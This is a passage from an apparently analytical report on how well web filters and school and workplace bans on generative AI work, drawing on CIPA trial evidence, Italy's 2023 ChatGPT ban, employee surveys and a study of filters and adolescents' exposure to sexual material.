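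Rarity is only part of the explanation, because EFF also used a strict standard. CIPA covers a narrow set of images, so blocking a gambling site counted as a mistake even when the filter had classified it correctly. Many of the blocked pages fell under optional categories like gambling. N2H2's "Free Pages" category, which covered anything on a free hosting service, blocked a school's list of its community partners. Another category, "Recreation/Entertainment", blocked a page on heroines of the Revolutionary War that a school librarian had made for fourth-graders.

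By the filter companies' own definitions, between a third and a half of the blocked pages were in the wrong category. This is a better measure of how often the software made mistakes. SurfControl, for example, filed a primer on punctuation under "Adult/Sexually Explicit", perhaps because it used the word "period". Most of the rest of the 97% were pages that the filters had been set to block.

EFF openly described the study as "more evidence to use in the ongoing legal battle against CIPA". The study's stated margins of error, well under one percentage point, are far too narrow for samples of about 300 pages. With a sensible correction, the figure would still be above 90%, and the study includes enough detail for readers to see how its criteria produced that figure.

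How much students lose depends on how many pages a filter blocks, as well as on the share of those blocks that are mistaken. In the settings that EFF thought schools most likely used, SurfControl blocked about one curriculum page in 280 and N2H2 about one in 31. The law required almost none of either product's blocks, but a student using N2H2 would have met about nine times as many. SurfControl blocked 70% of the pages with every category turned on, although EFF doubted that many schools used it that way.

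### What the library logs showed

The trial over CIPA in 2002 produced evidence from real users. Cory Finnell, a consultant hired by the government, checked the sites that filters had blocked at three public library systems in 2001. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reported that 53 of the 836 sites blocked in Tacoma, Washington, were mistakes, or 6.3%. The figure was 14.6% in Westerville, Ohio, over just three days, and 5.4% in Greenville, South Carolina. The court called these overblocking rates, but they are the share of blocked sites that were wrongly blocked.

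Greenville used N2H2, so the same company's filter appears to have been wrong about 5% of the time in a library and 99% of the time in EFF's study. Both figures could be right. Library patrons typed in whatever they wanted, and the court noted that patrons of all ages regularly tried to reach pornography. Finnell also accepted the filter company's definition of each category, while EFF used the legal definitions.

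The judges treated Finnell's figures as minimums because patrons knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites, and because some sites he had counted as correct blocks turned out in court to contain only harmless material. He suggested that those sites had changed since he looked, but he had saved no copies. The judges also objected that he counted each site once, however often patrons tried to open it. This could understate the number of people wrongly refused, but its effect on the share of blocks that were mistaken is unclear, since he also counted each popular pornography site only once. David Biek, who ran Tacoma's main library, sampled individual blocks instead. He found that only 2% were wrong by the filter company's definitions and 4% by the library's own policy, but he had kept no raw data either.

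Finnell's evidence on underblocking was weaker. He sampled pages that the filters had let through and found that about 1% of them should have been blocked. The court rejected this as an underblocking rate because he had divided by all the pages that got through, not by all the pages that should have been blocked. The two methods give very different results for the JAMA figures. At the loosest setting, about 67 of the 516 pornographic pages got through, an underblocking rate of 13%, but those 67 were less than 3% of all the health and pornographic pages that got through.

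Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard undergraduate, was one of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. For *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, he looked for sites that Yahoo's web directory listed under a heading such as "Government" but that a filter put in a category such as "Sex". He found 6,777 pages that at least one of four leading filters blocked. After he put his list online, one of the filters, Cyber Patrol, unblocked most of the pages on it, and his records showed a visit from an employee of the filter's maker. The list shows that the filters made thousands of mistakes, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because Edelman chose pages where he expected to find mistakes.

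The court also heard how such mistakes arise. Filter companies had between eight and a few dozen people to review pages, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. They often judged a whole site by its home page or its worst page. N2H2, for example, classified all of the magazine Salon as "Sex, Profanity" because of one regular column. Filter companies also blocked translation services, which students could use to reach forbidden pages, and rarely reviewed a site again after classifying it.

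Automatic classification has improved much since 2001, so the old error rates are a poor guide to current products. But filters still block whole sites, and a network filter can often do little else because encryption hides which page a user is opening. Siddique, the California student who avoids her school Chromebook, told The Markup that her Spanish teacher had collected links to Telemundo, a Spanish-language broadcaster, for a lesson. Every link led to a picture of a padlock. Her school also blocks all of Slate, which she discovered when she tried to read an article for a debate class.

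### Why institutions block more than the law requires

The JAMA study found that a loose filter setting blocks most of the material it targets, with only a small fraction of the mistaken blocks that a strict setting produces. Many institutions choose strict settings anyway. *Website Blocked* (Overaa, 2014), a review of research on school filters, cites a 2010 review of thirty public schools, most of which had set their filters to block more than CIPA requires.

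The American Library Association (ALA), which had sued to stop CIPA, looked for the reasons in its 2014 report *Fencing Out Knowledge*. According to School Library Journal's *ALA Report Confirms Negative Impact of Filtering on Student Learning*, the ALA blamed misreadings of the law, different ideas of what filtering is for, and the limits of the software. One example was Rhode Island, where schools blocked 89 categories of content and students could not open the websites of the American Civil Liberties Union, Planned Parenthood or the National Organization for Marriage. Blocking groups with such different politics suggests that the categories were broad rather than partisan.

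Fear of blame probably explains more of the overblocking than misreading the law does. Christopher Harris, a school administrator who chaired the committee advising the ALA office behind the report, said that he wanted open access as a librarian but worried as an administrator, because New York law makes him stand in for a parent. He said that a teenager who downloads pornography in a public library will probably just have to leave, while the same incident at a school could make tabloid headlines. An administrator who will be blamed for that incident, but will never hear about a student who gave up on a blocked page about contraception, has good reason to choose a strict setting.

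Stricter settings also apparently cost libraries nothing extra, because filter companies sorted the web into 30 or 40 categories and charged by the number of computers. Schools largely followed convention in choosing which categories to block. A SurfControl representative told EFF that most schools used a core set of ten, including chat, gambling and web-based email. Only one of the ten, "Adult/Sexually Explicit", came close to what CIPA describes. Many schools added a few more, commonly including "Sex Education".

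Some schools also block material because officials disapprove of it. In a 2024 investigation, The Markup found districts that blocked sex education and resources for LGBTQ+ students, including suicide prevention, as well as sites students needed for research. In CDT's survey that year, nearly a third of teachers said their school blocked content related to the LGBTQ+ community, and about half said it blocked information on sexual orientation and reproductive health. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because it would find more of the pages the school had decided to block.

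About 70% of both teachers and students told CDT that filters get in the way of students' assignments. The problem is therefore common, but the overblocking rate could still be low. If a filter blocks 1.4% of harmless pages at random, a student who opens 100 of them for schoolwork has about a three in four chance of being blocked at least once. A loose filter and a very strict one could therefore produce similar survey answers. CDT's figure does not measure how often each student loses something that matters, which is what would distinguish the two filters.

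### Asking for a page back

Unblocking on request is supposed to correct these mistakes, and the Supreme Court relied on it when it upheld CIPA in libraries. But the trial record gave little reason to think it worked well, because requests were rare. Fulton County's library system received about six a year, and Westerville had received fewer than ten since 1999. Greenville had received 28 since August 2000, although Finnell found 87 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks of its logs.

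Some of those 87 sites may not have mattered to anyone. Patrons rarely asked libraries to unblock sites, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania concluded that this reflected their reluctance to ask, not how well the filters worked. Mark Brown, who had researched cosmetic surgery for his mother after her breast cancer diagnosis, testified that he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off a filter. Of the libraries whose staff testified about using filters, only Tacoma's accepted anonymous requests. Decisions sometimes took between a day and a week, and staff usually judged whether a site was suitable for children even when an adult had asked.

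Schools had similar delays a decade later. Overaa reports a 2012 survey by the American Association of School Librarians in which 92% of respondents said they could ask for a site to be unblocked. But the district made the decision in 68% of cases, and the school in only 17%. Just over a quarter of respondents could get a site unblocked within a few hours, and one in five had to wait more than a week. A teacher who discovers a blocked site in the middle of a lesson can't use it for that class, even if the district later agrees to unblock it. Many teachers will plan around the filter next time without telling the district.

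Tacoma's method was better because corrections did not depend on anyone's willingness to ask. Biek periodically read the filter's logs and unblocked sites that he thought had been blocked by mistake. This took some staff time and reduced users' privacy. In the logs he also found what looked like attempts to reach child pornography, and he twice referred the matter to the police.

N2H2 let customers block the category "Sex" but allow any page it had also labelled "Education", "Medical" or "History". Edelman tested N2H2's filter with these exceptions turned on, and it still blocked 4,961 of his 6,777 pages, more than twice as many as any of the other three filters. Such exceptions work only if somebody has already noticed that a page deserves the label, and the pages that filters get wrong are often ones nobody has looked at closely.

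### What counts as a mistake under an AI ban

Web filters are designed to separate pornography from health advice, however badly they do it, but a filter that blocks the whole AI category does not separate harmful uses from helpful ones. If the rule forbids all generative AI, the software is working correctly when it blocks a student who only wants to find the mistake in her algebra. This is still overblocking when judged by the rule's purpose, but officials chose it in advance, and better software would not remove it.

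A complete block on AI stops every harmless use and every harmful one, so its overblocking rate is 100% and its underblocking rate is zero. The wrongly blocked share therefore equals the share of AI use that would have done no harm. That share is 80% if a fifth of students' requests to a chatbot would harm their learning or safety, and 20% if four-fifths would.

By this measure, a blanket AI ban could look much better than a web filter. Pornography is extremely rare among the pages students need for class, but harmful uses of AI may be common. More than half of the teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll thought students mostly use AI to avoid work. That is opinion, not measurement, but if it is roughly right, far fewer than 97% of the blocks would be mistakes. However, a complete ban blocks every harmless use of AI, while the filters in the JAMA study, at their loosest setting, let through nearly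 99% of harmless health pages.

Much of the disagreement over the bans is therefore about how common harmful use is and how much it matters to lose a good use, and both depend on the student's age. New York City Public Schools justifies its rule for younger grades by saying that generative AI can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning. Someone who thinks almost any chatbot use does this to a seven-year-old will think a complete ban overblocks very little. The same argument is much harder to make for a sixteen-year-old who writes a draft and then asks a chatbot for objections to it.

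A coarse rule also has practical advantages. Nobody has to judge individual conversations, and teachers do not have to argue about whether a prompt was acceptable. A temporary ban could also lead to tools with a better balance of good and bad uses if restrictions push suppliers to remove their products' worst features, as the New York parent Kelly Clancy hopes. But the JAMA results are a reason to look for intermediate settings before accepting the strictest one. Suppliers do not always offer such settings. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes the control Google plans to give schools as an "on/off" switch.

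AI bans will also lead to ordinary mistakes with borderline tools. Klein notes that some programs that read text aloud to students use generative AI. Lee, the Stanford researcher, thinks that districts mostly mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a problem for a student. If so, a block that also removes a read-aloud program is overblocking, since nobody meant to include it. Bans are just as likely to miss tools they were meant to cover. Samuels, New York's chancellor, acknowledged to the radio station WNYC that schools may have more AI tools than the 38 programs the city had identified, particularly as companies update their software. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports Samuels's demand that vendors "absolutely must communicate" such changes.

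### New York's exemptions

New York's ban has exceptions, although Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, criticised the city for imposing it "without exceptions". They serve much of the purpose that unblocking requests were supposed to serve for web filters. They differ a good deal in who decides and how much legal backing they have.

The strongest exception is for students with disabilities. Some have an Individualized Education Plan, which sets out the special education a school must provide, or a 504 Plan, which lists accommodations under federal disability law. If a plan includes assistive technology, the city must supply it whatever the AI policy says. The team responsible for the plan decides what the student needs. Officials gave Chalkbeat the example of eye-tracking technology for students with cerebral palsy.

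The city also promises that students with disabilities and English learners will keep "other necessary tools", even when no plan requires them. Officials' example for English learners was the Hello App, which the Education Department created to help them communicate with teachers. The public policy does not define "necessary", name who decides disputed cases or set a deadline for those decisions. It refers families with concerns to the school, its leadership team or the local education council.

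It is less clear whether the ban covers required tests. Chalkbeat reported that the reading and mathematics assessments students take on computers during the year would be exempt, but the district's policy page lists assessments only as an exception to the screen time limits. The difference may never matter, because a test can run on a computer, and even adapt its questions to the student, without generating any text. But a school that uses a test with a generative feature would have to find out whether the ban exempts it.

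The history of filters suggests that these exemptions will work unevenly. Those written into a disability plan are the most likely to work, because adults agree on them in advance and the student's family can legally enforce them. A student whose plan already names the right technology does not have to interrupt a lesson to explain why she needs it, so she avoids the embarrassment and the wait, two of the main weaknesses of library unblocking. If her needs change during the school year, she may still have to wait for a meeting.

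Getting the "necessary tools" promised to English learners seems similar to getting a website unblocked. Somebody has to notice that a student needs the tool, ask for it, and persuade an official who may be blamed for allowing AI but is unlikely to be blamed for a missing translation feature. Schools will probably approve familiar products, such as the city's own app, and hesitate over unfamiliar ones. A child who has just arrived in the country is also unlikely to know that the tool exists or to have enough English to complain that it is missing. Unless schools check for such cases themselves, many of the students the exemption covers may never use it.

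New York relies on suppliers to turn AI features off, so an exemption helps only if the supplier can leave a feature on for particular students. If the supplier can only turn it off for the whole district, or if the city has dropped the product, an exempt student loses access too, and her school has to find a separate tool and put it through the city's review. N2H2's exceptions for education and medicine had a similar weakness, because they could unblock only the pages that the company had labelled.

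In high schools, exceptions depend partly on whether the school seeks them. Any high school may apply for any of the five AI pilots, and officials review applications individually. This gives the city control over what it is testing, but a student who would benefit cannot ask for a place directly. Her school has to apply, win a place and put her in the right class. Jones, the Georgetown professor who supports a pause, would rather have schools or communities set their own policies than have large districts impose one rule. The 2012 librarians' survey supports her on one practical point, which is that decisions made far from the classroom tend to arrive too late for the lesson.

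New York could check fairly easily whether its exemptions work by publishing how many students receive each kind, how long decisions take and how often schools refuse. It could also review a sample of blocked attempts for needs that nobody reported, as Biek did in Tacoma. Without such checks, officials may receive very few requests and conclude that the ban does students very little harm. The federal judges rejected a similar conclusion about library filters in 2002, when they considered the libraries' unblocking figures.

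## Where blocked use goes

A student who reaches a block page can give up, ask for an exception, try to get around the block, or take out her phone. If she uses AI on her phone, the ban has moved her use without preventing it. A ban's effect depends heavily on how often this happens, which is hard to measure because the school keeps no records of that use.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a block stops B uses of AI a week, and a share d of them reappear elsewhere. Total use then falls by:

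B(1 − d)

If d is 0, every blocked use disappears. If d is 1, the ban changes only where people use AI.

The effect on risk also depends on how dangerous the new place is. If a supervised use carries 1 unit of risk and a displaced use carries r units, blocking B supervised uses removes B units of risk. The fraction d of those uses that move elsewhere adds back r × d × B units, so total risk rises whenever r is greater than 1/d.

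Suppose students at a school use AI 100 times a week, 60 of them on school systems, and a ban blocks 54 of those 60. If 70% of the blocked uses move elsewhere, such as to phones, about 38 move and 16 stop, so total use falls to about 84. Total risk still rises if using AI elsewhere is more than about 1.4 times as risky as using it on school systems. If it were twice as risky, the ban would cut use by about 16% but raise total risk by about 15%.

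| Share displaced (d) | Uses that disappear, out of 54 | Risk rises if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 10 |
| 30% | 38 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 27 | 2 |
| 70% | 16 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5 | 1.1 |

In practice, d varies from one use to another. A blocked use moves elsewhere if it is worth more to the student than the trouble of moving it. A student who wants jokes from a chatbot will probably give up, but one with an essay due in the morning will probably find another way to reach it. The uses that survive a ban are therefore the ones students want most, so a school worried about chatbot essays may find that essay writing is the hardest use to stop.

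The formula also assumes that nobody uses AI more because of the ban. But a person who sets up a private account to replace blocked use may start using it for other things too. If enough people did this, d would exceed 1 and total use would rise.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The most closely studied AI ban is Italy's, which covered the whole country. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Pollicino and De Gregorio explain in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* that the authority objected to the large-scale collection of data for training and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI responded by cutting off access to ChatGPT from Italy until 28 April.

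Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

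Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 52 points on the first working day, and the increase faded over the next three. The anonymity network Tor has unlisted entry points, called bridges, that are harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose by roughly 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

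Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost time finding a workaround and then returned to normal. The timing fits, but they had no data on ChatGPT use. VPN searches show that people wanted access but don't show whether they got it. When releases recovered, developers could have been using ChatGPT again, using another tool or working without one. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, was one alternative that still worked in Italy.

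A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on GitHub in the first two business days of the ban. Experienced users closed slightly fewer of the reported problems in their projects. The 50% fall is not among the new main results, so it should no longer serve as evidence of the ban's harm.

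The second paper notes that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people probably used these tools mainly on private devices at home. An employer that prevents circumvention may therefore push more use elsewhere.

Both papers covered only the first days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including all four weeks of the ban. It measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. By this measure, Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% over the whole ban and by 8.7% in its first week.

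The two teams disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers did more without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' productivity rose the most with it. The longer study seems the better guide to a ban that lasts months, because four working days is a very short time to judge software projects. But both studies count activity, which is a rough measure of useful work.

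Bonabi and colleagues explain that circumvention makes such estimates too small. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the 6.4% is an average over people who lost access and people who didn't. If half of the developers had kept their access, for example, the loss among the others would have been 12.8%. Nobody knows the true share, so the productivity figure doesn't give a value for d. Still, if nearly everyone had moved to a VPN or an equally good chatbot, output should hardly have fallen after the first few days. A fall across four weeks suggests that some use disappeared or the substitutes were worse.

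The most direct evidence on use comes from finance. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used measures for detecting AI-written text and found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The negative effects were larger for analysts with a technical background, who would presumably have found a VPN easiest to set up but may also have relied on ChatGPT the most. Text detectors make mistakes, and an analyst who rewrote the chatbot's sentences more carefully during the ban would look like one who had stopped using it. Still, this is good evidence that d was below 1 for at least one group of motivated professionals.

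Some commentary on the Italian ban was much more pessimistic. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) concluded in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* that such bans are likely to be ineffective. They analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X and found mostly hostility to the ban, along with users helping each other get around it. "Chatgpt vpn" and "pizzagpt", a substitute chatbot, were among the fastest-rising related searches on Google. But the keywords used to select the posts included "VPN" and "alternative", and people who quietly stopped using ChatGPT had little reason to post. Pollicino and De Gregorio mention reports of a 400% surge in VPN downloads, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many Italians downloaded VPNs before.

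### Scientists in countries without access

Longer restrictions give people more time to adapt. In 2023, OpenAI did not allow people in China, Russia or Iran to use ChatGPT, and opening an account required a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

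Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran it on preprints, which are papers posted before journal publication. By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Over the whole period, the share of flagged preprints in biology and medicine was about 8 percentage points higher in countries without access. The gap was about 2 points in a second group of preprints, mainly from computing, mathematics and physics.

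Bao and colleagues concluded that the restriction had been ineffective in science. At the least, many scientists got past it, helped by sellers who within months were offering ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers.

The restriction may still have reduced total use, because demand for ChatGPT probably differed between countries. A scientist who has to publish in English but doesn't write it easily has more to gain from ChatGPT than a native speaker. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again slightly higher where ChatGPT was prohibited. That makes a large reduction less likely, though China and South Korea also differ in ways other than access to ChatGPT.

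The study also compared countries with and without access during the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, and found no significant difference. This result is weaker than it looks because few scientists had used ChatGPT on a paper by early 2023, so there was little real use to compare. The classifier had also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts even before ChatGPT existed.

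The classifier also detects only a style of writing, so it would have missed scientists in permitted countries if they mostly used ChatGPT for coding or reading. The comparison is now out of date, since Baidu's Ernie Bot, China's first major legal chatbot, opened to the general public in August 2023.

For schools, the main difference is how much effort the alternative takes. Scientists in China needed a foreign phone number, while a teenager in Los Angeles may only need to take out her phone. However, the scientists' careers depended on publishing, and many school uses of AI matter much less to the student.

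### What happened in workplaces

Samsung Electronics is the best-known case of an employer that banned generative AI and later changed its mind. It imposed the ban in May 2023, just over a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information to ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung warned staff in an internal memo of penalties up to dismissal for violations, although the company soon added that the ban would be temporary.

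Samsung took about three years to reverse its ban. According to TechBriefly (2026), it began to change its position in late 2025, when it signed a partnership to resell OpenAI's business product. Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools* reports that Samsung's consumer devices division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung staff in Korea, and all of that division's staff worldwide, would get the business version of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

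Samsung has replaced its ban with an approved tool. The business version includes data protection and lets the company manage who has access, so Samsung may still be worried about leaks. The announcements give no figures on how much AI its employees used during the ban. Samsung may have changed course because the tools became more useful, the contracts became safer, or staff were using the tools anyway.

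In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 workers at thousands of employers in Denmark. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including teaching, law and software development. They saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT, but employers' restrictions often hindered their use of it. This is direct, though self-reported, evidence that restrictions prevent some use.

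A second survey, in late 2024, drew 25,000 responses from about 7,000 workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that about 43% of employers encouraged chatbots, another 21% allowed them and about 6% prohibited them. Bans persisted in some occupations that handle sensitive data or need high accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

The differences in use were large, even after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience:

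| What the employer did | Workers who had ever used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, chatbot or training | 41% |
| Provided a chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% among workers at employers that did nothing and 28% among those at employers that did all three. Encouragement made more difference than paying for a chatbot, which is surprising if lack of access is what holds people back.

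Four in ten workers had tried a chatbot with no help from their employer. But the group with no initiative doesn't show what happens under a ban, because it mixes employers that prohibited chatbots with others that allowed them or had no rule. Enthusiastic workers may also have pushed their employers into encouraging AI, in which case encouragement explains less of the gap.

Later Danish data show the same pattern. In Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), two in three employees used AI every day if their manager actively encouraged it, while three in five never used it if their manager didn't. These results suggest that people's AI use varies with their employer's attitude.

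### Surveys of unapproved use

The most alarming figures on unapproved use come from companies that sell software or advice to employers. PagerDuty, which sells IT operations software, commissioned a survey in which 66% of office workers said they had used AI for work while believing it was not permitted. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that the figure was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 people. According to HRreview's *Staff turn to unauthorised AI as demand outpaces workplace policies*, 88% of respondents had also shared work-related information with public AI tools, though that could include harmless details as well as sensitive material such as a customer database.

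The 66% includes workers who did this only once, so it shows that breaking the rules is common, but not how much use bans prevent. Workers may also be wrong about the rules. In another vendor survey, by the software company WalkMe, 34% of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. Only 21% said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, while 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved use (Fortune, 2026). Gallup found in the third quarter of 2025 that 23% of American employees did not know whether their organisation had adopted AI at all.

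Another widely quoted number comes from a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, which drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Fortune (2025) reported that only 40% of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools for work. The 90% figure is a share of companies, not employees, and one regular user is enough for a company to be counted.

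Other surveys include AI use that no ban displaced. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 poll by the career platform Resume Now in which 76% of 1,020 employees had used AI tools they found themselves. But 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so many had no approved tool to switch from. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, a summary of an international survey, reports that 70% use free public tools at work and 42% use tools their employer provides, though employers may allow the free tools.

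The research group Epoch AI found that 38% of employed Americans on free AI plans used them at least as much for work as for personal tasks, as did 58% of those who paid for their own subscription. People evidently do a lot of work on personal accounts, so these are an obvious place for blocked use to go, but Epoch's figures do not separate workers under a ban from everyone else.

Workplace Insight's *People are simply ignoring bans on AI use at work* describes a British poll by the communications firm Definition. In it, 54% of employed adults used tools like ChatGPT at work, "despite" 25% of businesses banning or significantly limiting them. These two figures don't show how many people ignored a ban, because the 54% could all work for the other 75% of businesses. Some respondents did say they were ignoring bans, and most of those said it made them more productive.

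The survey question closest to d came from the advisory firm EisnerAmper, which surveyed American desk workers with a degree who had used AI for work in the past year. Security Magazine's *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned* (2025) reports the result in its title. If the workers who would ignore a ban accounted for 28% of the blocked use, displaced use would have to be about 3.6 times as risky as supervised use before a ban raised total risk.

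The real figure is probably higher than 28%. The people most determined to continue are likely to be the heaviest users, so their share of the use would be larger than their share of the users. Some people who expect to obey a ban will also change their minds when a deadline approaches. On the other hand, people can tell a pollster that they would defy a hypothetical rule without risking anything. The answer is a weak guide to d, but it suggests that many people who use AI at work would not automatically carry on.

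### How much student use is out of reach

Schools first need to know how much of students' AI use ran on school devices and accounts before the ban. If that share was small, even a ban that works on every school laptop may make little difference to students' total use. In the hypothetical example, the share was 60 uses out of 100. If it were only 20, the same block and the same rate of displacement would cut total use by about 5%, not 16%.

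The two large districts have not published this number, and no one could calculate it from the logs in Los Angeles because they don't include students' private use. Workplace figures are a poor substitute because students do some of their work at home, while employees may do most of theirs on company computers. For now, any value of d for schools is a guess based on how students work and what the ban removes.

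Homework is the easiest use to move to another time. A student who can't open a chatbot at 2 p.m. can open one at 8 p.m., and the delay doesn't make the assignment any worse. She may not even think of this as getting around a rule.

Classwork is different because a student needs the answer before the lesson ends. She can still get around the block with her phone unless the teacher can see it or the school restricts phones too. Less of the blocked use for classwork should therefore move elsewhere, and how much moves should depend more on the school's phone policy than on its web filter.

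Age probably matters even more. Most seven-year-olds don't have a chatbot account or much freedom to open one. Schools also supplied much of the AI that New York is removing from the younger grades, inside products such as reading tutors. A second-grader whose reading tutor stops generating hints is unlikely to look for them elsewhere at home. For embedded AI that students never asked for, d could be close to zero.

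This suggests that New York's rule for younger children would reduce total use more than a similar rule for teenagers. Los Angeles also applies its block to high school students, who have the most homework and the easiest access to alternatives, so d is probably highest for them.

### Why a leaky ban can still reduce use

Moving blocked use elsewhere takes effort, and even a little effort puts off many people. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans rarely end copying but may discourage casual users. Most students who got past school web filters in 2023–24 did so only occasionally. A block that adds two minutes to every question could stop most of the questions that would have taken ten seconds, but it will not stop someone who needs help with a whole assignment.

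People also learn from a ban what others expect of them. The best evidence for this comes from the Danish surveys, in which workers used chatbots much more when their employer encouraged it, even if the employer didn't pay for a tool. Discouragement may work in the opposite direction. A student who could easily use a chatbot at home might decide not to because her teacher has explained why the class is doing without it. A block page alone is unlikely to have this effect.

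The effect of inconvenience probably weakens over time. A VPN or personal account mostly needs to be set up only once, which may be why searches for VPNs in Italy jumped and then faded within a week. Norms could also weaken as students discover that their friends ignore the rule, or strengthen as a new class arrives that has never used a chatbot at school. A measurement of d from the first month of a ban could therefore be too high or too low for the second year.

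The evidence from Italy and Denmark makes it unlikely that nearly all blocked use moves elsewhere, and the evidence on scientists makes it just as unlikely that a block eliminates use among people who badly want the tool. For high school homework, it seems plausible that more than half of blocked use moves elsewhere, because the alternative is free and easy to reach, but nobody has measured the share.

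### How to measure d

The value of d is the increase in AI use outside school systems divided by the decrease inside them. If use on school systems falls by 54 a week and use elsewhere rises by 38, d is about 0.7. But use elsewhere might have risen anyway as more students took up AI, so the calculation needs a comparison with similar schools that have no ban.

A district could get a good estimate of displacement by introducing a ban at different times in different schools, in random order. Before and after each start date, researchers would ask students anonymously what they had used AI for in the past day, on which device, and through whose account. The questions would have to cover evenings and weekends. Anonymity matters because a ban gives students a reason to hide their use, and hidden use would make the survey underestimate displacement.

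New York and Los Angeles have missed the chance to do this with their first bans, which began everywhere on the same day. New York's cutoff after eighth grade helps only a little, because high school students face tight limits too. AI companies may be able to fill part of the gap by comparing when people in Los Angeles used their chatbots before and after 2 September with the same months in a city that had no ban. A shift from school hours to evenings would be a sign of displacement, although separating students from adults would be hard without examining their accounts more closely than many parents would like.

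Some of the data needed for workplaces may already exist. If about 6% of the 25,000 workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's second survey had employers that prohibited chatbots, that would be around 1,500 people. Comparing them with workers in the same occupations whose employers merely allowed chatbots would be far more informative than another poll about secret use. In the United States, Epoch AI asked 469 people who had used AI for work in the past week whether they used a free plan, their own subscription or their employer's. Also asking about the employer's rules would show whether people under a ban use less AI in total or just use more of it on their own accounts.

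## Whether blocking makes users safer

A filter can block every forbidden request and still do little for students' safety, because students may see the same material on another device, or the material may not be what harms them. Accuracy tests measure only whether the software blocks a request. To find out whether filters protect young people, researchers have to compare what happens to young people with and without them.

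Most researchers who have tried to measure whether filters make users safer studied filters at home. Almost every American high school student has a filter at school, so there are few unfiltered students for comparison.

### How many households must filter to spare one adolescent

The largest comparison is *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018). The two University of Oxford researchers first analysed a 2010 survey of 13,176 young people aged 11 to 16 in 25 countries, nearly all of them in the European Union. Interviewers asked parents whether they used parental controls or other ways to block websites. The young people wrote down privately whether they had seen various sexual images online in the past year and sealed their answers in an envelope.

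In homes without a filter, 23.2% had seen at least one kind of sexual image, compared with 16.5% in homes with one. Przybylski and Nash turned such differences into a "number needed to filter", which they adapted from a measure doctors use to judge treatments:

number needed to filter = 1 ÷ (share exposed without a filter − share exposed with one)

If filters caused the whole difference, about 15 households would have to use one for a year to spare one adolescent (1 ÷ (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15). The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

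| Images seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Households needed to spare one adolescent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 |

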